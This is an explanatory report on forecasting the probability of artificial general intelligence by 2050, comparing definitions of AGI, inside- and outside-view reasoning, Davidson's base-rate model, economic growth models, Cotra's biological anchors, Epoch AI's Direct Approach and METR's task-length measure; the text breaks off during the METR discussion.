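# The probability of AGI by 2050: inside-view and outside-view forecasts and their use in economic prediction

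## What counts as AGI, and what inside and outside views are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasts of its arrival by 2050 vary widely. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives AGI a 75% chance by 2045, while the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives it about 40% by 2050. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but did not reach even odds for the automation of every occupation until 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. Some groups expect an intelligence explosion much sooner, meaning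 a runaway acceleration in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, titled a November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

These forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself, and partly because the questions use different thresholds for AGI and some don't allow the answer "never". Forecasters also reason in different ways, some from how AI development works and others from how similar hopes turned out in the past.

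### Where each definition sets the bar

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about two milestones four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording used in 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could be built counts even if no employer has bought one. Physical work is included, so neither milestone has been reached if only people can wire a house. The two milestones sound almost identical, yet respondents date them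 more than half a century apart, and the survey team cannot determine why.

Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people revised, describes full automation of labour as a milestone that requires economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey's wording excludes deployment. The meaning of HLMI has also changed. Müller and Bostrom's earlier questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply, so plotting the old and new HLMI dates on one line compares different events.

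The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the bar does not rise if AI makes people better at their jobs. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of performance but is less precise about the share of tasks required.

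Transformative AI means AI that changes society or economic growth as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its capabilities. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, instead uses capability thresholds to resolve its questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these thresholds involve robotics.

| Milestone | What machines must do | Robots | Cost | Adoption |
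|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, better than human workers | Needed for physical tasks | Below human cost | Not needed |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Needed for physical occupations | Below human cost | Not needed |
| Transformative AI | Whatever changes society or growth on the scale of the industrial revolution | Only if the effect depends on them | No set limit | Needed, because the effect has to occur |
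| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Not needed | Up to five times human cost | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |
| Weak and strong AGI (Metaculus) | Reach set thresholds of capability | Needed for some thresholds | No set limit | Not needed |

No definition in the table is the strictest in every respect. A system that did all of a lawyer's desk work at three times a lawyer's pay could pass LEAP's cost test but would fail HLMI's. A system that did office work flawlessly and at almost no cost, but couldn't do physical work, would also meet LEAP's definition but not HLMI's. Transformative AI might arrive before either if a narrower set of abilities were enough to remake the economy, or well after both if firms and regulators moved slowly.

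Some people can say that AGI already exists because they use a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 23 of them (22.3%) answered that AGI exists. Only 3.9% thought it impossible to build. The poll asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. This definition doesn't require the system to do every task and, as Playtech gives it, sets no condition on price, robots or use in the economy. A researcher could therefore consistently answer yes to Cybernews and tell LEAP that AGI is decades away. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact share.

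Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years and a 25% chance that it is under three. An economic forecast that assumes AI is adopted as soon as it is capable will therefore put the effects too early.

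Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### What a percentage or a median year means

A probability "by 2050" is the cumulative chance that AGI arrives in any year up to and including 2050. If T is the year of arrival, the forecast is a curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which never falls as t increases. The median is the year when the curve crosses 50%, so "a 50% chance by 2042" and "a median of 2042" mean the same thing. The median year is not necessarily the most likely single year.

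Alexander's forecast has the usual long tail of late dates. He gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the second quarter of his probability takes seven years to accumulate and the third takes eleven. He gives no figure for 2050, but it must be at least 75% because cumulative probability cannot fall. A median in the 2030s does not show how long the tail is, so two forecasters with the same median can differ a good deal about 2050.

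Surveys build such curves from very few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the rest gave probabilities for fixed years. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The headline median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Because a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, the average can represent a respondent who believes that HLMI will never come only as someone who expects it extremely late.

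LEAP deals with "never" by asking two questions, and here a hasty reader can go wrong. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050. The chance by 2050 is then a product:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts' median year of 2050 is conditional, so it implies a 40% probability of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50% that an unconditional median would imply. The experts give a 20% probability to AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, or the panel failing to agree, so each conditional probability has to be multiplied by 0.8. Their conditional 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and their conditional 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 on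 a straight line between the published points. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate questions, and possibly no panelist holds both. The forecast event is also an agreement among panelists, who might recognise AGI some years after it exists.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to forecast HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecasts leave out the possibility of a war or a collapse in research funding. An estimate of the unconditional probability of HLMI by 2050 has to allow for such events, and the survey gives no figure for that allowance.

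### Inside and outside views

Inside and outside views come from research on why plans run late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; published as an article in 1979) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how well other novels sold. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give distributional information too little weight.

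Kahneman and Tversky used the term "internal approach" for forecasting only from the parts of the case at hand. They traced to it what they named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 60%, and people don't do that multiplication intuitively. In the "external approach", the forecaster sets aside the list of hazards and looks at how long such projects usually take.

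The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later. Kahneman credits them to himself and Tversky, but Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, says in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman coined them in about 1993. Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, contains the story that made the distinction famous. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage.

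In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how many months it would take to finish a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long other teams that had started from nothing had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had eventually given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He judged this team to be slightly below average. The group carried on as before and finished about eight years later.

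The first set of answers was an inside view, based on the details of the project. The expert's second answer was an outside view, based on a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the expert's own first guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Kahneman also says that the closeness of the outside view to the actual eight years was "surely a fluke", and that the case for the method has to rest on general grounds.

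Neither view has to displace the other. Kahneman and Tversky proposed to start from the average of the reference class and move towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such intuitions have proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 0.6 and gives a corrected forecast of 8,800. Knowing about the particular case also narrows the range of outcomes less than people suppose. With a ρ of 0.4, the interval for the particular book should still be 92% as wide as the interval for all books of its kind.

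The formula needs a class average and a track record, and both are hard to find for AGI. Kahneman and Tversky described some forecasting problems as essentially unique, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, and said that experts on these problems have only singular information. Where cases differ too much to compare directly, they suggested comparing a different quantity. For example, percentage cost overruns are comparable across technologies even when the costs themselves are not. Forecasters disagree about whether any such change of quantity gives a sound reference class for AGI.

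### Who forecasts, and how they reason

An inside view is a way of reasoning that anyone can use. People often confuse it with the view of an insider because the terms sound alike. In AI forecasting, an insider is someone who researches or builds AI.

| | Reasons from the particulars (inside view) | Reasons from similar cases (outside view) |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | An engineer at an AI company who forecasts from planned training runs and the weaknesses left to fix | An AI researcher who argues that the field's past predictions of human-level AI failed, and moves her own date back |
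| **Outsider** | A superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) who extrapolates benchmark trends and explains why they should continue | An economist who counts how often technologies with similar ambitions arrived within a few decades |

Alexander is in the lower left cell. He is not an AI researcher, and he bases his dates largely on a graph of how long a task AI systems can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He gives some probability to dates after 2045, partly to account for what he calls the outside-view argument.

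Being close to a project pulls people towards the inside view. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. In a later experiment, observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience and overestimated how long the work would take.

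The optimistic bias vanished when Buehler and colleagues told people to connect relevant past experiences with the task ahead, even though these people were still forecasting their own work. The students' predictions also correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. An insider can therefore be well informed about which things will come first and still be wrong about the dates. It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to AI, since a researcher who forecasts AGI is predicting the progress of a whole field and not only her own work.

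Insiders also disagree with one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Both groups are insiders, so a result for "AI experts" depends on how many of each a survey reached.

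The terms are also used more loosely now. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records that some writers use them to contrast first-person and third-person perspectives, and others to contrast one's private judgement with a judgement that takes account of other people's disagreement. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things that people around him called an outside view, which included base rates, deference to expert surveys and a feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction. Trend extrapolation and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared both there and on his list of inside views. Trend extrapolation counted as an inside view when it came with an argument for why that trend was the right one. He objects that base rates from real reference classes have earned some trust, which people extend to the other practices because they share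 the name. He would drop both terms and have forecasters name the method they used, such as a reference class, a trend or deference to someone else.

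## Estimating from base rates

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, bases his forecast on failed attempts to build AGI, because there are no earlier AGIs to count. The report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Davidson asks what probability of AGI someone could reasonably hold if they had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people take as the start of AI research. Each year, this person learns only how much labour and computing power went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

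### From Laplace's rule to a formula

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observations, then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same result.

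For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those odds. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

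His remedy is to replace the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/m. This amounts to starting with one imaginary success and m − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(m + n). The chance of failing k more times in a row is

(m+n−1)/(m+n) × (m+n)/(m+n+1) × … × (m+n+k−2)/(m+n+k−1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (m+n−1)/(m+n+k−1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

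P(AGI within k trials) = k/(m + n + k − 1)

Counting every year from 1956 to 2026 as a failure gives n = 71, and the years from 2027 to 2050 give k = 24.

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Median further wait after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 25% | 72 years |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 17% | 120 years |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 12% | 170 years |
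| 1/300 | 299 years | 6% | 370 years |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 2% | 1,070 years |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.8% | 3,070 years |

Seventy-one years of failure lower an optimist's forecast much more than a pessimist's. The yearly chance has dropped from 1/2 to 1/73 at m = 2, but only from 1/300 to 1/371 at m = 300. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance by 2050 therefore can't justify that figure by pointing to decades of failed research. On this model, they must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

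No value of m raises the probability of AGI by 2050 much above Laplace's 25%, so a forecast like Scott Alexander's 75% by 2045 must be based on something other than the number of years since 1956.

The formula assumes a particular speed of learning from failure, which Davidson adjusts with the number of imaginary successes, v. The chance on the next trial after n failures then becomes 1/(m + n/v). With v = 0.1, fifty failures would cut an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/600, which he finds much too drastic, while with v = 10 they would cut it only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, a range in which the choice makes little difference. At m = 300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

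### Choosing the first-trial probability

The value of m matters more than any other input, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has explicitly tried to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Used directly, that median gives m = 76 and about a 14% chance of AGI by 2050. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so Davidson makes a conservative estimate of m = 300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success within a century of work. His optimistic estimate is m = 50, and he finds it hard to defend any value above 3,000.

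Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumes that there have been two such transformations, adjusts for the faster pace of modern technological progress, and gets an upper limit of 1/130 on the yearly chance of AGI. He also applies the method to other technologies that researchers are now trying to build. If each had a high yearly chance, the model would predict implausibly many world-changing inventions per decade, so he sets a second upper limit of 1/100. The best data are on famous mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved each year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

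He calls all four arguments "fairly weak". Together they lead him to a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

The start date matters less. Starting the count in 2000 rather than 1956 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% at m = 300. The year 2000 is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then. Weighting every year equally would then lower the probability to 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability is about 3%.

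### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and a count of calendar years ignores them. Davidson therefore tries a second kind of trial, a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. He justifies the percentage with a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. If φ is below 1, as twentieth-century research data suggest, then A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. Each 1% rise in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, however old the field is. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in R has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If he had counted each researcher-year as a trial instead, exponential growth in the field would have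 concentrated most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, which he thinks is far too confident.

He sets the new first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the yearly version if AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI publications have grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field, and the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The same adjustment to the 2050 example multiplies both n and k by 2.5. At m = 300, the chance rises from 6% to about 11% if the field keeps growing at 11% a year until 2050.

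A third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run to date. This requires a way to convert research into computing power. OpenAI found that over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. At m = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the most expensive training run by that date costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He also considers estimates based on the brain and on evolution, some of which start counting trials much later, and these bring his central figure for computing-based trials to 15%.

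Counting trials by research effort instead of calendar years raises the forecast mainly because effort is growing unusually fast. If spending or the number of researchers levelled off, each year would contain fewer trials, and the difference between the two forecasts would shrink.

### Averaging over rival versions

Davidson gives each version an initial weight, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight away from those that made AGI likely before 2020. Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight. By 2020 the weights have moved to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. Leaving the weights equal would have given 9.5%.

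| Estimate | First-trial probability (yearly trials) | Weight: start in 1956 | Weight: yearly trials | Weight: researcher-year trials | Weight: computing trials | Weight: AGI impossible | **AGI by 2036** | **AGI by 2100** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1000 | 100% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 1/300 | 85% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| High | 1/100 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 18% | 35% |

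Davidson sets the weights by intuition and expects other people to reach different results. His headline figures don't include one for 2050, but in a 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, puts the probability of AGI by that year under his model at 11%.

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, largely because fewer years would remain. The lower figure now applies, unless one counts existing systems as AGI.

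### Discoveries, growth modes and world output

Other outside-view models use different historical data. One model in Epoch AI's review starts with an estimate of the share of discoveries needed for AGI that researchers have already made, and assumes that new ones will keep arriving at the steady rate seen since 1945. It gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2050. The true rate could be slower, since researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, or faster, since many more researchers are now looking.

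Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. For the distant past, Hanson used a series that Brad De Long had built partly from population figures, and revised it to reflect newer estimates of prehistoric population. Three periods of exponential growth describe the series well: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred, which is eight or nine doublings. Hanson says the data suggest, though only "weakly", that if the pattern continues, a new mode might appear within a century and the economy would then double in days.

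His work concerns economic growth, so using it to forecast AGI takes another step. A later model in Epoch AI's review treats the number of economic doublings between growth modes as random, and combines this with a judgement of how likely AI is to cause the next transition or soon follow from it. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. These estimates depend heavily on the distribution chosen for the waiting times, because one with a fatter tail implies a much longer wait. The three modes contain only two transitions, too few to show which distribution is right.

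The same history can also be read as one continuous acceleration, and *A note on historical economic growth* treats both readings as possible. David Roodman took the second in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Open Philanthropy. He followed earlier work by Michael Kremer, who linked population growth to the growth of technology over a million years. The core of such a model, without random shocks, is

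dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where Y is world output and a is a positive constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger, and the equation sends output to infinity at a finite date. Real output can't become infinite, so the trend has to break at some point, but growth could become extremely fast before it does. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, takes Roodman's projection to imply growth of more than 30% a year starting between 2043 and 2065.

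This projection fits recent history badly. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that growth has been roughly constant since 1900. Continuous acceleration would have made it rise. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, though he accepts that this time may be different. His dates are for economic growth, so to turn them into a probability of AGI, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely AI is to be the cause.

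### Objections and replies

Every base rate depends on a choice of reference class, and AGI belongs to many, including research goals, forms of automation, hard software problems and old dreams. Academics who reviewed Davidson's report suggested several classes that he had not used. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Another was the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version, as from Charles Babbage's computer designs to Alan Turing's. Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would give. Even within the range of first-trial probabilities he finds defensible, from 1/3000 to 1/50, the yearly model's chance of AGI by 2050 runs from 0.8% to 17%. Historical data can't determine which class is right, so the estimate still depends on the forecaster's judgement about AGI.

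Daniel Kokotajlo's advice in *Taboo "Outside View"*, to drop the term and name the method, is most persuasive here. Davidson's model combines priors with reference classes, Hanson's argument is closer to an analogy, and Roodman's is a trend extrapolation. Described this way, none of them is automatically credible because of the research on planning, in which forecasters could look at many finished projects of the same kind. "Outside view" can still serve as a loose name for all three, as long as nobody treats the name as evidence of accuracy.

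Some critics reject the idea of a trial. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of Davidson's model, argues that a "first trial" is not well defined and has no sensible probability, and calls the model "useless". Treating 1957 as a separate attempt at AGI with the same chance of success as 2027 is certainly odd. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but doubts that it drives his results. He built alternative models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence before AGI is possible. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same across models, the alternatives gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about fifty years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the original model's. This similarity depends on not knowing how many steps remain.

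The model's greatest weakness is that it leaves out what today's systems can do, so it gives the same probability for 2050 whether they can barely hold a conversation or can do most of a programmer's job. Davidson excludes this evidence deliberately, but his calculations show how much it could matter. Using Laplace's rule, he gets a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one capability is missing. If three independent capabilities are missing, and researchers have worked on each since 1956, the chance falls below 1%. In 2021 he thought that the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years. A forecaster who thinks the gap has since become small should raise the probability instead.

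Another limitation is that the judgement behind the 1/300 figure would hardly change if AGI were defined as something slightly easier or harder to achieve, although survey answers can shift by decades depending on the wording. Davidson also did not test the method on past predictions. He suggested listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well the method would have forecast them, but left this to future research.

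Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, makes more limited use of these models. He separates estimates of when transformative AI will arrive from "angles on the burden of proof", and puts Davidson's and Roodman's work in the second group. The burden-of-proof objection is that a claim as strange as transformative AI this century deserves almost no credence without overwhelming evidence. Karnofsky answers that AI research has a short history and rapidly growing investment, so its success in the near future should not be very surprising. He also thinks that the hype around early AI predictions is often exaggerated. He forecasts about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 but reports 13% for Davidson's model, so most of his confidence comes from other evidence. He acknowledges that the case comes largely from one institution. Outside academics had reviewed Davidson's report,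 but nobody outside the institution had reviewed Roodman's.

Davidson likewise presents his result as a starting point, to be updated with whatever the model leaves out. In his formula, the odds of AGI within k trials are k to (m + n − 1). With yearly trials and m = 300, the odds of AGI by 2050 are 24 to 370, or about 1 to 15. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 15 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. At m = 3000, the evidence has to be 128 times as likely. Strong evidence about current systems could plausibly reach a ratio of 15, but 128 is much harder to reach.

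The evidence also has to be new. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's computing-based trials has already counted the expected growth in computing power and can't use it again to raise the estimate. Nor can a sceptic use the decades of failure to lower it, because every version already includes them.

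## Estimating from computing power and task length

Inside-view models use the evidence that Davidson left out. Early models estimate how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Newer models start from what AI systems can already do, measured by the length of the tasks they complete or by how much they speed up the people who build them. The forecast dates have become much earlier. In 2020 the best-known model had a median date in the 2050s, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist before the end of 2027.

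### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI) in 2020, when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train an AI with as much computation as it took to produce human intelligence in nature. Epoch AI's staff found her model the most compelling of the inside-view models they reviewed in 2023.

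Nobody knows how much computation transformative AI requires, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. The smallest is the computation that one human brain performs in a lifetime, and the largest is the total that evolution performed on the way to the human brain. For the estimates in between, she based the size of the network on the number of parameters in the brain or the genome, then estimated the computation needed to train it. That amount depends on what she called the effective horizon, which is roughly how much computation each training example requires. The horizon is short for a network that learns from single words and much longer for one that learns only from finished projects, which must complete a whole project for each example.

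These stand-ins run from about 10^24 operations to 10^52, a gap of 28 orders of magnitude. Cotra weighted them by judgement to get a probability distribution for the requirement, R. She then projected the computation available to the largest training run in each year:

E(t) = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The chance of transformative AI by year t is the chance that the computation needed to train it, R, is no larger than E(t), the computation available by then, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", put this chance at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

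Because the three factors multiply, an error in any one growth rate compounds over the years. Suppose that spending grows by 40% a year, each dollar buys 30% more computation every year, and algorithms improve by 30% a year. E then grows 2.4-fold a year and takes 16 years to rise by six orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve by 200% a year instead, the same rise takes eight years. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, reviewing her inputs later, judges her close on spending and hardware prices, but puts algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, where she had assumed 30%. She based the 30% mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task.

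In 2022, using the same framework, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and her probability of it by 2050 to 60%. She had lowered her estimate of what an AI would need to do to be transformative, and had become more confident that larger versions of existing systems would be able to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the framework in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In his view, the computation required for AGI falls as programmers learn more. He also pointed to a failed forecast from 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

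Cotra's biological anchors are easier to defend as loose upper limits than as estimates. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so people who know something about learning should be able to do it with less computation. But an upper limit doesn't give a median, and Cotra's median depends on how she spread the probability over 28 orders of magnitude of computation. The lower end of her range was too low, since companies have already trained models with more than 10^24 operations without transforming the economy.

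### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from measurements of language models rather than from biology. Its Direct Approach uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers train it with more computation. If the errors are so small that a judge would need a very long passage to tell the model's writing from a person's, the model can probably replace the person on work of about that length. The scaling laws then give the number of operations needed to train such a model, and the rest of the calculation resembles Cotra's. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the median arrival year for transformative AI is 2036, and the probability that it arrives by 2050 is 70%.

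Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reran the model with inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters and experts answered the same long-run questions.

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly gain from algorithms | Median year | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 34–91% | 1.6 to 4.5-fold | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
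| XPT experts | 6–20% | 1.4 to 1.7-fold | 2052 | 49% | 74% |
| XPT superforecasters | 6–11% | 1.2 to 1.6-fold | 2065 | 38% | 66% |

Spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithms. The tournament's forecasters finished in October 2022, before some of the research Epoch AI used was published.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly by the organisers, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The question counted only a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak, and someone could expect very capable AI without expecting such growth. But because the model used the superforecasters' own inputs, most of the disagreement must come from their doubt that enough computation would lead to such growth at all, rather than from their view of how much computation there will be.

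### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how well AI systems do actual tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI researchers needed such a measure because AI systems master each new benchmark within a few years, and scores on an easy test can't be joined to scores on the harder one that replaces it. METR put three sets of tasks on one scale by timing human experts. One set has 66 short software development steps that take between a second and half a minute. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR fits a curve to each AI model's success rate against the time humans take, and the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

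METR at first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, puts the revised trend since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

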